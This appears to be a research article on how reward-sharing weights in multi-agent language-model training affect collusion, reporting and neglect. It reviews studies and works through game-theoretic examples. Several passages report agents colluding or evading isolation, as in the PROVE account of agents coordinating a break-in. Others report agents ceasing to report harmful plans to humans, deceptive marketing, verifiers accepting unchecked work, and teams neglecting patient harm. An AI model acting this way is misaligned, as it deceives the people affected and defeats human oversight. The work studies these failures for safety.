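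*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of noise from the effect of changing the goal. With three agents, the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as a signal that credited each agent more precisely, and the less noisy signal did not improve training. With nine agents, a per-agent signal beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Another test used exact gradients, which have no noise, in eight small systems. In all eight, giving all the credit to a single winner did worse than sharing the reward.

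## Would training agents on less of their teammates' reward make them safer?

The weight on a teammate's reward also determines how much an agent gains from that teammate's misconduct. Suppose B earns 4 by breaking a rule, and the designer gives A a reward of 1 for reporting it, which takes the 4 away from B. If B's reward has weight $w$ in A's objective, reporting changes A's objective by $1 - 4w$, so A reports only if $w$ is below 0.25. With full sharing ($w = 1$), A reports only if its reward for doing so is more than 4. Similarly, if a harmful plan lowers A's own reward by 1 and raises its teammates' combined reward by 4, A gains from joining only when $w$ is above 0.25. This is the safety argument for narrow objectives, in which each agent learns mostly from its own reward.

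Agents have already coordinated against the people running them. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 used a package repository as a message board and coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: miscoordination (agents with compatible goals fail to work together), conflict (their goals clash) and collusion (they cooperate when they shouldn't). Training agents on less of their teammates' reward is a remedy for collusion, but it also gives them more reason for conflict, as when selfish agents stripped the orchard of apples.

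### The link to myopic training

The argument resembles an older one about myopic training, which rewards an agent only for the immediate results of its actions. *Partial Agency*, an October 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, considers a network that learns to answer questions one at a time. Suppose the network could make the next question much easier by answering the current one slightly worse. Training would weaken whatever in the network caused the worse answer. The better answer to the next question would strengthen whatever produced it, which may be a different part of the network. Training therefore does little to push the network toward manipulating its later questions.

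Individual rewards separate agents in a similar way, because A's update leaves out what B gains from A's help. Training then weakens A's tendency to give up reward to help B, whether by making a pass or by covering something up. Demski was writing about an agent's influence on later questions and on other players' reactions, so applying the argument to teammates' rewards extends it.

Demski also describes how the separation can fail. Training can strengthen the manipulation if the same part of the network takes both the loss and the gain from it. This could happen in teams that share one network, because B's updates also change A. However, Jha and colleagues' agents shared a network and still withheld their numbers.

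A deeper objection is that an agent may still care about a kind of influence that its training ignores. Demski notes that a network could act myopically throughout training while having less myopic values. The essay tentatively concludes that learning produces limited agents by default, because it depends on repeating similar episodes, although Demski had long assumed that attempts to engineer such limits would fail. *The Credit Assignment Problem* goes further, conjecturing that every learning method brings some myopia, though Demski does not claim to find this very likely.

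The second essay also shows that rewarding each part separately doesn't prevent free-riding. In the classifier systems that John Holland began developing in the 1970s, small rules passed reward to one another for useful work. Some rules accumulated reward by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

### Which methods narrow the objective

Difference rewards and baselines don't narrow an agent's objective. If A learns from a difference reward and B breaks the rule, A still scores 4 more by keeping quiet than by reporting, before counting the designer's payment, because the subtracted term is the same whether or not A reports. COMA and value decomposition leave the same incentive in place. Freed and colleagues' decoupling drops only the rewards of teammates whom an agent can't affect, so B's reward stays in A's objective because A's report affects B.

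Step-by-step difference rewards narrow the objective, but they are a poor safety measure because they leave out the later benefits of good actions as well as bad ones. A designer who wants A to gain less from B's misconduct has to lower the weight on B's reward and accept worse teamwork.

### Selfish agents still gain from influencing others

Even an agent trained with zero weight on its teammates' reward has reason to influence a teammate whose behavior affects its own reward. In a variant of the take/assist game, B must give up work that earns it 2 to be ready. If A assists and B is ready, B passes straight back and A scores.

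| | B is ready | B does its own work |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes** | A 3, B 0 | A 3, B 2 |
| **A assists** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 2 |

B is ready 20 percent of the time. A can call for B before the move, which lowers A's reward by 0.5 and raises the chance that B is ready to 80 percent.

| A's plan | A's average reward | B's average reward | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take, without calling | 3 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
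| Assist, without calling | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Call, then assist | 3.7 | 0.4 | 4.1 |

With zero weight on B's reward, A calls B away from its work, so A gains 0.7, B loses 1.2 and the team loses 0.5. An agent trained on the team reward takes and leaves B alone. A stops calling once the weight on B's reward exceeds about 0.58, so in this example a higher weight removes the incentive to manipulate. If B is also learning from its own reward, it may learn to ignore the calls, but A then gains from finding another way to draw B away.

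Something similar happens when a language model coordinates others. One of the known failures listed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* is "pseudo-parallelism", where a coordinator with a bonus for parallel work starts helpers that do nothing useful.

Selfish agents can also collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that Hammond and colleagues treat markets as a standard setting for collusion, and sellers in a market normally count only their own profits. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 per round while both keep prices high. One that undercuts the other earns 8 once, and a price war then leaves each with 2 per round. Keeping prices high is at least as good for a seller when

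$$\frac{5}{1-\gamma} \ge 8 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds for any discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5 or more. Neither seller cares about the other's profit, but each cares about its own future profit, which depends on how the other responds. Zero weight on the other's reward prevents this kind of collusion only if the designer also shortens the agents' time horizon, or trains them on one round at a time so that no later response enters the return. That is closer to the myopia Demski wrote about, but it would also make the agents worse at long tasks.

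### Harm that no agent's reward counts

An agent trained with zero weight on its teammates' rewards has no incentive to avoid harming them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent training made models from several families greedy in every social dilemma tested. In one bargaining game, the agents truthfully told each other what they held, then each proposed to take all the coins.

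Changing the weights on teammates' rewards also does nothing to protect people outside the team. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Deception increased the reward because the reward included sales and votes but not the harm to the audience. A team trained on the sum of such rewards would have the same incentive to deceive. *Open Problems in Myopia* makes the related point that an agent can be myopic about many different goals, so its safety depends on which goal it has.

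### How little evidence varies the reward

No published experiment seems to have trained the same team with different reward weights and then measured how often its agents cover for one another or join a harmful plan. The closest evidence is about neglect. An agent that has learned to withhold a number would have no more reason to pass on a warning. Jha and colleagues' team-trained agents weren't always careful either, and sometimes trusted a teammate's report without checking it or submitted a wrong answer even though they had all the information.

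*Sharing is caring* (2026) compared individual and shared rewards in a simulated supply chain with a factory and a retailer. Penalizing each agent for the other's shortages lowered the chain's overall performance. Under the shared reward, the chain did best when the factory's messages were always false. This is one small simulation, but it shows that sharing rewards doesn't guarantee that agents do best by being honest.

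Zarov and colleagues ran the most detailed safety tests of agents trained on a fully shared reward. They tested their language-model agents in three simulated scenarios at ten points in training, with 30 runs each time.

| Scenario | Did agents take part in the harm? | Reports to humans at step 50 | Reports to humans at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | none did | every run | at most 7% of runs |
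| Signing a doctored safety report | at least 99% refused | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Joining a cyberattack | none did | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

Reports of the doctored document fell to about 37 percent before recovering. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents refused to join even when other agents kept pressing them. The shared reward therefore did not make the agents join harmful plans, but over the same training they mostly stopped telling humans about those plans.

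If the safety argument for narrow objectives is right, reporting should fall. Training also made the agents more attentive to one another. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. But cooperation fell in a stag hunt, where the share of agents that chose to hunt dropped from 98 to 56 percent.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded it. Agents trained only on their own task scores wouldn't be rewarded for reporting either, so they would have no reason to report a teammate or to cover for one. The experiment had no comparison group trained on individual rewards, so it can't separate the effect of sharing rewards from the effect of training in general.

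### Neglect in deployed teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager split a programming job among eight coders. In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, with instructions to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so they had to choose.

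The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two less capable models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviors. They call this diffusion of responsibility. In a second job, building a news recommender, the gap was 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviors explained it less well.

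Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification. *Worse Together* (2026) similarly found that agents each serving a different user often did worse than a single coordinator, and that a team lead could help.

These experiments changed how the teams were organized, not the rewards the models were trained on, so they are not evidence about reward weights. But the coders kept to their own modules and left dangers in the whole system to others, and rewarding each agent only for its own part could plausibly strengthen that habit.

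### Agents that check each other's work

Separate incentives should matter most when one agent checks another. Luo and colleagues studied pairs of agents that, over ten episodes, each solved a task and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule let an agent accept only after reading its partner's complete work log, but the messages were too short to carry the log, so the only permitted verdict was to reject. Both agents received a reward of 10 for each verdict that matched whether the work was correct.

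The partner's work was correct 87 percent of the time, so accepting it unread earned an average of 8.7 from that verdict, and rejecting it earned an average of 1.3. The agents kept notes between episodes, and after feedback that their rejections were wrong, many convinced themselves to abandon the rule. Before any further training, both agents accepted without the log in 65 percent of episodes.

This reward was shared, but narrowing it would not have helped. If each agent earned only the 10 for its own verdict, accepting unread would still earn 7.4 more than rejecting. A penalty for accepting bad work would have to be large to change that. On a scale where a verdict earns $+1$ or $-1$, the extra penalty would have to exceed about 11, or 196 if the partner were right 99 percent of the time.

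Luo and colleagues instead based the training reward on evidence. With the full log, an agent earned 1 for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. Without it, the agent earned 0 for rejecting the work and lost 1 for accepting it, whether or not the work was correct. After training on 192 shorter interactions, both agents accepted without the log in 1 percent of episodes, and their success on their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.5 percent. When they paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, and the untrained agent did so in 69 percent.

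It may also be better to train agents this way before they start colluding. Luo and colleagues cite *Sticky Collusion* (2026) for the finding that colluding agents kept accepting unverified work after experimenters removed their incentive and replaced their partner.

The training reward in *PROVE* also weighted the partner's reward differently for different kinds of action. Each agent's verdicts earned only its own evidence-based reward, so it gained nothing from its partner's verdict when deciding whether to accept. Its messages earned the average of both agents' rewards, because a message can give the partner the log it needs to check the work. If messages had also earned only the agent's own reward, it would have had less reason to let its partner check its work. Luo and colleagues didn't test these weights separately, so it isn't clear how much they contributed.
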